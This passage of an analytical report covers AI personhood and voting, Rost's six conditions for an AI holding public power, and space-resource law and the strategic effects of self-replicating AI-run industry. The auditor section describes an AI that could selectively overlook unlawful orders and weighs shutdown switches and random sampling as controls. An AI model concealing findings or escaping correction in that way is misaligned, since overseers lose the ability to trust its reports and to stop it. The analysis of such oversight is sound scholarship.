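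Rawls's followers could respond by adding sentience to the definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that nobody has an agreed test for sentience and that people can't prove their own either. They also think a liberal state should not inspect anyone's inner life before granting rights. That position is not fully neutral, because a citizen who believes that only feeling beings have interests would see her vote diluted on the basis of a doctrine she rejects. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can answer that their test uses observable abilities and needs no theory of consciousness, but people disagree about which abilities should count. They report that a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood.

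Even if some AI systems were persons, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not simply give them the same rights as humans. "One person, one vote" works because people are easy to count, but an AI system could split into a thousand copies before an election and merge them afterwards. If each copy had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could win an election by making more copies. If all the copies shared one vote, that would include copies that had lived apart for years and come to disagree. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power and need one another's cooperation, which may not be true of a being that can live indefinitely on electricity.

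Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore ask whether people and artificial persons might live under separate constitutional orders, with relations somewhat like those between nations under international law, and perhaps with individuals able to opt into the other order. Separation would keep AI voters from outnumbering people in human elections, but the two orders would still share land and power stations and would need a joint body to settle disputes. Equal representation in that body would remove the incentive to multiply, but it would also make deadlock likely, which would favour whichever side could better do without the other. The human order would need its own police and soldiers, and if those were machines, people would have to be sure which order they obeyed.

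Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recommend that researchers measure how close AI systems are to having the two capacities, and that society discuss whether to create artificial persons. If such persons can arise only by design, not building them would avoid the voting problem.

### Rost's six conditions

AI systems could hold public power without having votes. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks whether a superintelligent system could do so legitimately. He sets six conditions and treats each as necessary. He illustrates them with existing institutions and applies them to a single, well-aligned superintelligence that has a limited remit and that people can formally override.

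| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions and accept its right to make them | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It is open, answers to somebody and faces consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
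| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, appointed for six months at most | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it has no uncontrolled power over them | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot, and its remit does not creep | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
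| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

Rost's most useful finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together. Even if a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another. But people might be unable to judge a superintelligence's reasons, its performance or their own grounds for complaint, and that inability would remove several checks at once.

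Since Rost takes his conditions from democratic theory, a critic could say that he has guaranteed a negative verdict. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results. This shows that the conditions can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but the failure of legitimacy still follows almost directly from the assumption that people can't understand the system's reasoning. Rost accepts that better tools might solve that problem if the reasoning turned out to be merely hard to read.

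The conditions are easier to judge when applied to a modest proposal, such as letting the parliamentary auditor suspend a defence ministry order until a judge rules on it.

*Legitimacy.* In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret risk score when sentencing, but only with warnings about its limits. Rost reads the ruling as allowing the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. The auditor could meet that standard if it had to name the order and say which law the order broke, in terms the judge could check.

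*Accountability.* The committee could plant unlawful orders, count how many the auditor found, and replace it if it missed too many.

*Corrigibility.* Someone would have to be able to switch the auditor off, or it would hold power of its own, but it would be useless if that person were the president. Parliament might control the switch, with a court's consent. Rost's example of the Roman dictator Cincinnatus illustrates the risk of relying on the auditor's cooperation. Cincinnatus resigned after winning his war in sixteen days, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he didn't.

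*Non-domination.* The auditor's most dangerous power might be its ability to report one minister's unlawful orders and overlook another's. Human staff would need to check a random sample of the orders it had cleared. If it concealed 100 unlawful orders over a year, staff who checked 2% of all orders would have an 87% chance of catching at least one. Ministers would also need a quick way to challenge a suspension.

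*Subsidiarity.* A court would have to be able to enforce the auditor's boundaries, because success in defence would tempt parliament to extend the auditor to policing, taxes and schools, perhaps with a proper vote each time. An advisory limit would be weak. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to an EU proposal on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew the proposal, but it had been free to proceed.

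Several auditors from different developers would be safer than one, although models from different companies share many errors. The committee would also have to keep enough human staff to continue a reduced service if all the auditors failed.

The auditor does far better than Rost's superintelligence as long as judges can check its findings. If the auditor began to suspend orders for reasons no judge could understand, the court would have to trust it blindly or ignore it. Parliament could forbid such suspensions, but the auditor then could not stop violations that only a superintelligence could explain.

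## Who may own resources beyond Earth under present law?

A national constitution can determine who controls AI systems within the country, but it can't create rights on an asteroid that other countries must respect. Those rights depend on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a few national laws and some non-binding declarations. The treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space. The United States, Luxembourg and Japan let companies own the material they extract there, but governments disagree about whether the treaty allows this.

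Space resources, broadly defined, are energy, materials and locations beyond Earth. Most of the law concerns materials, and the current disputes are largely about ice near the Moon's poles, which could supply a base with drinking water or be split into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October. It had 109 parties according to an American executive order of April 2020, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title. Every major space power is a party. Four articles in the treaty's text (United Nations, 2002) bear most directly on ownership.

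Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use outer space, with free access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies, and requires that this be done for the benefit of all countries. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars nations from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means." Running a lunar base, even for fifty years, would therefore give a state no claim to the ground beneath it.

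Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. The state must authorise and continually supervise them, and make sure they comply with the treaty. A mining company would therefore struggle to argue that the ban on "national" appropriation leaves it free to claim a crater in its own name.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to one another's interests. If a state has reason to believe that its project could cause harmful interference with another's, it must consult the other state before proceeding, and a state that fears interference may request a consultation. The article doesn't set a deadline, provide for an arbitrator or require the states to reach agreement.

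### Owning the ice without owning the ground

The treaty never mentions mining. Those who think a company may own ice it extracts from the Moon point out that Article II covers outer space and celestial bodies but doesn't mention material removed from them. Article I grants a freedom of use, and most uses of ice consume it. Luxembourg's legislators also drew an analogy with the high seas, which nobody may own but where fishers own what they catch, according to Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources*.

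Opponents can reply that "any other means" is a very broad phrase, and that a government can't grant title to something it doesn't own. The fishing analogy also has a weakness, since lunar ice doesn't reproduce as fish do. Minerals on the deep seabed are a closer comparison, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States never joined, put those under an international authority. Governments were still divided in 2025. According to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), some told the UN space committee that national laws permitting commercial extraction were incompatible with Article II, while others defended the laws.

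The permissive reading seems stronger on the text alone, because a freedom to use space would hardly permit a working base if it forbade consuming anything found there. But miners also need to sell what they extract, and a right to use ice does not obviously include a right to sell it. Neither reading specifies how much a company may take.

### The Moon Agreement

Diplomats tried to settle the question in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement. It declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and extends its rules to every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth. Under the agreement, nobody may own natural resources "in place," which suggests the drafters thought ownership might begin once someone had removed them.

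The parties also promised to create an international regime to govern mining when it is "about to become feasible." The regime would have to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped explore the Moon. The agreement doesn't plainly ban commercial mining in the meantime, but it requires any mining to be compatible with the future regime's aims. It expressly allows scientific missions to keep samples and use lunar minerals to support themselves.

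The United States and Russia stayed out of the Moon Agreement mainly because of its common heritage clause, according to the International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. A country that had paid for a lunar mine would have to share the proceeds on terms that nobody had yet written, and countries without a space programme would help to write them. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, counts 18 parties as of January 2018, none of which launched its own astronauts.

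Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) thought most of the criticism of the Moon Agreement was unjustified. They argued that legal rules for the Moon were needed to attract investment as well as to prevent conflict. But President Trump wrote in an April 2020 order that the United States does not regard space as a global commons. He also told the secretary of state to object whenever anyone treated the Moon Agreement as customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

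### Four national laws

The *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* became law on 25 November 2015. It entitles American citizens, a term that includes companies, to possess, own, transport, use and sell any space resource they obtain through commercial recovery. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body.

The entitlement holds only "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States." If the treaty did forbid owning extracted ice, the Act would give a miner no right to it. In 2015 Congress told the president to recommend which agencies should authorise and supervise mining, but it did not create a mining licence. According to an article in The Space Review, the definition of a space resource, any "abiotic resource in situ," is too broad because it could include land. That reading is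 hard to reconcile with the disclaimer and with the entitlement's limit to what a miner has "obtained."

Luxembourg's parliament passed its law on 13 July 2017, and the law took effect on 1 August, according to the Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017). The Council of State, which reviews bills, had given a negative opinion on an earlier draft, according to The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*. In the official English version, the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), the first article reads in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned." Other translations use "appropriated" instead of "owned," which is awkward because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits national appropriation of outer space.

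Luxembourg's conditions are much more detailed than the American ones. A company needs written authorisation for each mission and must have its registered office and central administration in the country. It must also disclose its main shareholders, assess the mission's risks and show how it would cover them. The fee ranges from €5,000 to €500,000. The authorisation lapses after 36 months without use, and mining without authorisation is punishable by up to five years in prison. The shareholders needn't be Luxembourgers, so investors from anywhere could set up a company there.

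Japan's law dates from 23 June 2021 and came into force on 23 December, according to the Library of Congress' *Japan* (2021). Under Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities* (2021), a miner has to submit a plan stating the purpose, place, period and methods of the work. The prime minister then normally publishes these details online, partly to prevent disputes. A licence holder who mines material according to the plan and takes possession of it with the intention of owning it becomes its owner. None of the Act's provisions may unjustly harm the interests of other states exercising their freedom to explore and use space.

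The United Arab Emirates has changed its rules most often. Its main statute is now *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023*. *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* sets separate rules on resources and, according to Legal Wires, repealed a set issued two years earlier. Enforcement is recent, and Aletihad's *UAE Space Agency announces 90-day grace period for space sector entities* (2026) reports that operators had 90 days from 27 July 2026 to obtain the licences they needed.

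| Country | Who can get a right | To what | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2015) | American citizens and companies | Ownership and sale of resources they obtain | Compliance with treaties, federal authorisation and supervision |
| Luxembourg (2017) | Companies based in Luxembourg | Ownership of space resources, a term the law leaves undefined | Authorisation for each mission, vetting of owners and managers, cover for risks |
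| Japan (2021) | Operators licensed to control spacecraft from Japan | Ownership of what they mine and possess | An approved plan, usually with public notice |
| United Arab Emirates (2023, new resource rules 2025) | Operators approved by the UAE Space Agency | Permission to explore for, exploit and use space resources | Compliance with the resource rules, insurance or guarantees |

The American, Luxembourg and Japanese statutes do not limit how much a company may take, although Luxembourg's ministers can set limits for a particular mission. None of the three requires a payment to other countries. A Luxembourg court would presumably uphold a Luxembourg miner's title, but a court in a country that reads Article II of the Outer Space Treaty more strictly would not have to.

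### The Artemis Accords and the Chinese-Russian base

The executive order of April 2020 also required American diplomats to seek international support for mining. Six months later the United States and seven partners, including Japan, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Artemis Accords, a set of legally non-binding principles for civil space exploration. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026.

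The signatories to the Artemis Accords affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation, leaving open the possibility that some extraction does. They also endorse safety zones, which are areas around a site where another operator's activity could cause harmful interference. A signatory that creates one should announce it, keep its size in proportion to the work and end it when the work ends. Other signatories should give notice and coordinate before operating inside it. A safety zone does not give anyone ownership of the ground, and the principle of free access still applies.

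China and Russia have not signed the Accords. In 2021 they agreed to build their own base, the International Lunar Research Station, and they plan to have a basic version near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. Both are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, so its rules would apply between the two groups even though the Accords would not. Thailand and Senegal have joined both programmes.

### The United Nations working group

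The only forum in which all these governments are negotiating about mining is a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. According to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), the group has to study present law and practice, assess whether more rules would help, and draft "initial recommended principles." The committee would have to adopt these by consensus, and the General Assembly might then endorse them.

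The group's chair is Steven Freeland, who had defended the Moon Agreement alongside Jakhu and Hobe. In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, Freeland and Ahmed (2025) sorted members' proposals into topics with broad common understanding and clauses without it. The first category mostly restates the treaty, but it adds, for example, that states would consider the interests of countries that can't yet mine and would restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable. Even in this category, square brackets mark disputed words on almost every page, including in the definition of space resources, where it is unsettled whether solar energy is excluded.

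Most of the points that matter to a mining company are in the second group:

- a statement, in nearly the same words as the Accords, that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation;
- permission for states to set up temporary safety zones;
- a duty to avoid exhausting a deposit or destroying a celestial body;
- a duty to consult, before starting work, any state that might suffer harmful interference.

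Rules for sharing the benefits appear only as something a later revision might develop. One member proposed that states consider creating an international body to monitor compliance.

After several months of talks, there was still no common understanding on the first of these points in the October 2025 draft, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). The *Iran Statement at the 65 Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, called in April 2026 for mining to stay within the established framework of international space law, a condition the Americans would say their mining already meets.

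The group's timetable is tight. At the April meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Freeland reported that governments would receive a consolidated draft by early September 2026. Up to six further meetings would follow, starting on 24 September, with the aim of reaching consensus in 2027. Since the committee decides by consensus, a single government can block a clause. The group will probably meet its deadline only if it omits the extraction clause or words it so that each side can keep its own interpretation. A separate UN team is considering lunar coordination. UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists a paper that the team's co-chairs submitted to the committee's June session on a possible international mechanism for lunar activities.

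### Two miners in one crater

Suppose an American company, with its government's authorisation, is mining ice in a crater four kilometres across near the Moon's south pole. A Chinese company plans to land 300 metres from the drill.

The United States can't keep China out of a crater by claiming it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars the United States from owning the ground, and Article I gives Chinese craft free access to it. Arriving first gives neither country a right to ice that is still buried.

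The ice in the company's tanks is safer. The company owns it under American law. China might not recognise that title, but under Article VIII of the treaty the company still owns its tanks and drill on the Moon, and they remain under American jurisdiction if they are on the American registry. The rival would have to break into the company's equipment to take the ice. So the dispute over extraction may have less effect on who holds the ice than on whether foreign buyers and banks accept it as the company's property.

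The landing is a more urgent problem, because rocket exhaust can blast dust and stones across the surface. If China has reason to believe that this could harm the mine, Article IX requires it to consult the United States before landing. If it doesn't, the United States can request a consultation. But China may still land after consulting. If the lander strikes the drill, Article VII makes China liable for the damage. Liability for damage from dust and stones is less clear, because the article covers damage "by such object or its component parts," and lawyers could dispute whether this includes debris thrown up by the engine.

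The United States could declare a safety zone with a radius of two kilometres, which would cover the entire crater if the drill stood at the centre. An Artemis signatory would be expected to coordinate before entering, but China has made no such promise and might call the zone a disguised occupation. The zone is also supposed to end when the work does, which would give the company a reason to prolong the work.

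Once both companies are drilling, the law rewards speed. Suppose the crater holds 12,000 tonnes of recoverable ice and each company extracts 100 tonnes a month. The Americans alone would have had a ten-year supply. With a rival, the ice lasts five years and each side gets half. If the Americans triple their rate, they get three-quarters of the ice, but it runs out in two and a half years. Oil companies that drill into a shared field have the same incentive to rush. Governments often make them operate the field jointly, but no government can order that on the Moon.

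Little would change if both countries had joined the Moon Agreement but nobody had yet created its mining regime. The two miners could still race, though under better procedures than those in Article IX. Each country would have to consult the other on request, any other party to the agreement could take part, and the UN secretary-general could help settle the dispute. A station could occupy only the area it needed and could not impede free access.

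### A vanished asteroid and a distant star

The permissive reading depends on distinguishing a celestial body from the material a miner removes from it. On a small asteroid, that distinction can disappear. A rock 50 metres across, with twice the density of water, has a mass of about 130,000 tonnes. A company that removes 1,300 tonnes has taken 1% of it and left the rest open to everyone. If the company keeps mining until nothing is left, it will own all the asteroid's material without ever having owned the asteroid, and nobody else will be able to use it.

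Article II forbids appropriation by "use," and using up a whole asteroid looks like a clear example. But the treaty doesn't define a celestial body or specify how much of one can be used before it counts as appropriation. The American Act entitles a miner to any asteroid resource it obtains, with no exception for using up the whole asteroid. The proposed UN duty not to destroy a celestial body would settle whether this is allowed, but governments disagree on that clause, among others. Losing one small asteroid would matter little because there are so many, but the same legal question would arise for a large one if machines could dig fast enough.

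The Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty has no such limit, so no state may claim the Moon or a planet orbiting Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. A state that registered a probe sent to another star would keep jurisdiction over it. The status of machines the probe built from local rock would be less clear, because Article VIII of the treaty protects the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body" but treats them as a kind of object launched from Earth.

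Article VI would also require continuing supervision. Proxima Centauri is 4.2 light years away, so a government that queried its probe would wait more than eight years for a reply. It would have to build the supervision into the probe's software before launch and rely on that software not to drift. The duty to consult other states would be useful only before departure, when few of them might have plans for the same star.

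Any party can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would take about 42 years to arrive, so a government could launch it while still a party, give notice the next day and be free of the treaty about four decades before it arrived. Many lawyers think non-appropriation would still bind the government as customary law. Even so, on the permissive reading, the probe could use up whatever it found as long as nobody claimed to own the place.

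## How would advanced AI raise the stakes of owning space resources?

Under the reading of the Outer Space Treaty that favours miners, a company may keep whatever it extracts, without limit. This matters little while nobody can extract much. AI could change that if it controlled machines that build more machines out of local rock. Within the solar system, a country or company with such machines could turn a brief technical lead into a lasting advantage in resources, perhaps in a few decades. A separate argument is that whoever first claims other stars, which hold nearly all the resources anyone could ever reach, might keep them for as long as civilisation lasts.

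### The Sun's output

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them:

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.2 billion ≈ 2³¹.

An economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth could double its energy supply about 31 more times by expanding into space. After ten doublings, it would have about a thousand times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would have outgrown any rival that stayed on Earth, without fighting a war. Much of this energy could run computers, which don't have to be on Earth. A signal from Mercury's orbit takes between four and twelve minutes to reach Earth.

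Growth alone does not turn a lead into dominance. Suppose two countries both double their space industry every year and one starts a year early. It stays twice as large as the other while both keep growing, but the latecomer catches up once the leader runs out of sunlight to collect. The lead becomes permanent only if each country keeps the orbits and asteroids it has occupied. A country that is k doublings ahead then ends up with a share of

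2ᵏ ÷ (2ᵏ + 1).

That is 67% for a lead of one doubling, 80% for two, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten. A ten-year lead amounts to ten doublings if industry doubles every year, but only two if it doubles every five years. If growth sped up as industry expanded, the leader would do even better.

### When Earth would run short

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly 1/8,500 of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Using all of that sunlight would require covering the oceans and fields. Waste heat would limit nuclear power, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Reactors that supplied 1% as much power as the incoming sunlight would add almost as much heat as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would.

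That 1% is about 85 times present energy use. Humanity would take 150 years to reach it at 3% growth a year, but less than seven years if AI-run industry doubled every year. So Earth's energy will suffice for many decades unless AI causes explosive growth, and people who doubt that it will have little reason to rush to settle who owns Mercury.

Companies may move some industry into orbit sooner, to save money. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. At the present launch cost of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, the extra energy doesn't justify the expense. At $100 per kilogram, a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would cost about $35 billion over five years, compared with $37 billion to $43 billion on Earth. The saving is modest because the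 computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in either place. Nobody could replace broken chips in orbit, and Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing power would be lost each year.

Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will matter much before 2030, but thinks they could make up most new capacity during the 2030s. It says energy on Earth is not a fundamental constraint, since companies can build their own gas and solar plants. A reader of Forethought's newsletter put the chance of $100 launches by 2032 below 5%.

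### Machines that build machines

An industry that imports its parts from Earth can't double many times. Suppose a factory in space makes 99% of its own mass from local rock and imports the rest, mostly chips and precision parts. To grow from one million tonnes to two million, it would need 10,000 tonnes from Earth. That is about 67 flights of Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, at 150 tonnes each. After ten doublings, the next one would take about 68,000 flights.

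Robots would therefore have to do almost everything on site, including finding ore, refining it without the water and air that industry on Earth relies on, making their own chips and repairing one another. An AI system that could design such a factory would still have to test it, which could be slow. For example, engineers might need two years of testing to discover that a furnace lining lasts only that long in a vacuum.

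The speed of copying matters as much as self-sufficiency. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying probe whose working part weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to reproduce. At that rate, 31 doublings would take more than 15,000 years. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) is much more optimistic. But nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and the argument for outgrowing rivals depends on one that can do so within a few years.

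### Who can reach orbit

Until such machines exist, nearly everything in space has to come from Earth, and SpaceX carries most of it. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) reports that SpaceX's share of the mass sent to orbit worldwide rose from less than 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025. Its share of American launches by mass was 94%. The paper uses launch data that Terzi compiled with Francesco Nicoli. The university's summary, *SpaceX's hold over orbit matches East India Company's grip on maritime trade* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), puts the world share at around 75%.

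These figures overstate how much other customers rely on SpaceX, because 72% of its launches in 2025 carried satellites for its own Starlink internet service. If Starlink made up the same proportion of its cargo by mass, SpaceX carried only about half of all non-Starlink cargo. But capacity matters more here than market share, and SpaceX could use its Starlink launches for other purposes.

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India Company, which in the 1820s carried at most about 72% of the tonnage shipped between Europe and Asia. The true share was probably lower, because the figure counts all British trade with Asia and the company had lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. Britain hesitated to restrain the company for fear of losing ground to rivals, and took over its territories only in 1858, after famine and fiscal crisis. Marcuzzi and Terzi think the United States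 is similarly tempted not to restrain SpaceX, for fear of losing ground to China. The United States also depends on SpaceX. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts in 2025, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station.

The analogy has limits, and Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. The East India Company also had its own army, months from London by sea, whereas SpaceX launches from American soil, where the government could seize its rockets. So the comparison is better evidence that a government can become dependent on a supplier than that the supplier will own the asteroids.

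Starship could widen the lead. Forethought's cost estimates depend on reusing both stages, with about ten flights each bringing the launch cost down to $93 per kilogram. *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) reports that SpaceX planned to catch both stages at the launch tower on Starship's fifteenth test flight, on 13 November. SpaceX instead diverted the booster into the sea for safety and sent the upper stage into orbit for up to 22 hours. The flight still ended in a catch, according to the headline of *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*

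Estimates of SpaceX's lead differ. Marcuzzi and Terzi put it around ten years ahead of its competitors, counting from its first reusable booster in 2015. Forethought puts Starship's nearest rivals three to five years behind. China's Long March 9, which would lift a similar load, is not due to fly before 2030.

### Could the United States shut rivals out?

Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (November 2026) discusses why Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. By Marcuzzi and Terzi's figures, the American share in 2025 was about 85%, which is nearly six times the rest of the world's combined share, and a 99% share would be 99 times the rest.

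Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could use that lead to "pull up the ladder" behind it. It might do so with Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence with interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can hit a climbing ballistic missile could probably also hit a rocket carrying a satellite. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, blinding them with ground-based lasers, or striking American launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

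Restraint does seem likely, because a blockade would break the treaty's guarantee of free access and would mean shooting down the rockets of nuclear powers. A blockade would also be least effective against self-copying factories, the machines that matter most. A 500-tonne seed factory needs only four Starship-sized loads. If interceptors stopped 90% of a rival's rockets, four loads would still get through in 40 attempts on average. The rival's factory could then grow without further launches, though it would be some doublings behind.

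The leader would be vulnerable too. If its space industry started at 1% of the size of its rival's whole economy and doubled every year, it would need almost seven years to catch up. Throughout that time, missiles could reach its launch sites and control centres, and everyone could see it catching up. It could outgrow its rivals peacefully only if they let it, so they might demand a share in return. Parrack and Davidson think American launch dominance could shape a bargain with China even if no space race takes place.

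### Eternity in six hours

The Sun is one of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy beyond our own. They wanted to show how puzzling it is that nobody has seen aliens, since older civilisations could have done the same long ago. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, but a probe launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach any of about 4.1 billion galaxies.

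Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. An acorn weighing one gram can build an oak, which makes more acorns. They therefore allow 30 grams for the "replicator," the part of the probe that copies itself, including its AI and its arms. Nearly all the rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down, because nothing at the destination will stop it. The plan has four steps:

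1. Robots cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels and use the power to mine rock and throw it into space.
2. Factories turn half of the rock into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Each batch takes five years, but growth is so fast that Mercury is gone in 31.
3. The collectors capture a third of the Sun's output, and electromagnetic launchers use it to fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy.
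4. Each replicator that arrives lands on an asteroid or planet, builds its own collectors and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

The time needed for the third step depends on how the probes slow down and on how heavy the replicators are.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
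|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None, slowed by cosmic expansion | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The title comes from the fusion row. The last row is realistic only for the most distant galaxies, where cosmic expansion would slow a probe by most of its speed. The last column uses Freitas's 500-tonne replicator as an upper limit on mass. Even a wait of 11,400 years is short compared with a flight of millions of years, so a patient civilisation could send heavy replicators. A single government might be able to send light ones soon after an intelligence explosion, but it could hardly send heavy ones that soon.

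Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. They plan for 40 probes per galaxy so that one gets through. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes for the farthest galaxies.

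The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* identifies overheating as another problem. Towards the end of the 31 years, a large fraction of the Sun's power would be going to Mercury, and much of it would turn into heat. All of the Sun's power would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvin, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If half the energy used became heat and the surface had to stay below rock's melting point of 2,000 kelvin, dismantling the planet would take about 850 years.

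The heat problem is a stronger objection to the 31-year schedule than to the launches. The essay suggests thinner collectors, which would need less rock. If 1% of Mercury were enough, the same heat limit would allow the work to be finished in about 14 years. The launches don't need the whole swarm either, since 1% of it could supply the energy in 25 days instead of six hours. Energy is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. It is much less certain that anyone can build a 30-gram machine that survives millions of years in space and then starts an industry on an asteroid.

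Armstrong and Sandberg also explain why a government might send probes even if it had no use for other galaxies. A dissident group that left at close to the speed of light might never be caught. To prevent that, the government could send "police probes" everywhere first. A rival government could reason the same way, so each would have a motive to hurry.

### Would first claims last?

Reaching a star first matters much less if someone else can take it later. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought's MacAskill argues that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, meaning that technology makes them much easier to hold than to take, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Owners might sell or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

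The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest case for defence, in an analysis that Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between two technologically mature civilisations, each occupying a whole galaxy, with the galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

*Laser beams* arrive without warning and could destroy a planet almost at once. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could therefore hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

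Projectiles travelling near the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. At 90% of light speed, though, the defender would have up to 250,000 years of warning. Over that time, a sideways push of one metre per second would carry a projectile nearly eight billion kilometres off target, unless it could correct its course.

Invasion ships have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They must also carry their braking fuel from home, as Millidge emphasises in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets, an invader travelling at 80% of light speed would have to launch about 450,000 tonnes for every tonne it landed.

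This argument is strong for galaxies, assuming no surprises in physics, but weaker for neighbouring stars. Proxima Centauri is 4.2 light years from the Sun, about 600,000 times closer than the galaxies in the example are to each other. A projectile travelling that distance at 90% of light speed would give less than six months' warning, and the same sideways push would move it only about 15,000 kilometres, slightly more than the Earth's diameter. An invader travelling at a tenth of light speed would need to launch only about 3.3 tonnes for each tonne it landed. The defender would still have its industry nearby and perhaps decades to prepare, but it would lose most of the advantage that comes from distance.

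Defence can also reduce the energy a civilisation gets from its stars. In Wiblin's ideal defence, a civilisation takes its stars apart and scatters the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, which is less efficient than surrounding each star with collectors. A civilisation that used collectors would have more energy but would be much easier to destroy. It might then have to rely on the threat of retaliation, as nuclear powers do now. Such threats can keep borders stable for a long time, but they are less reliable than effective defences.

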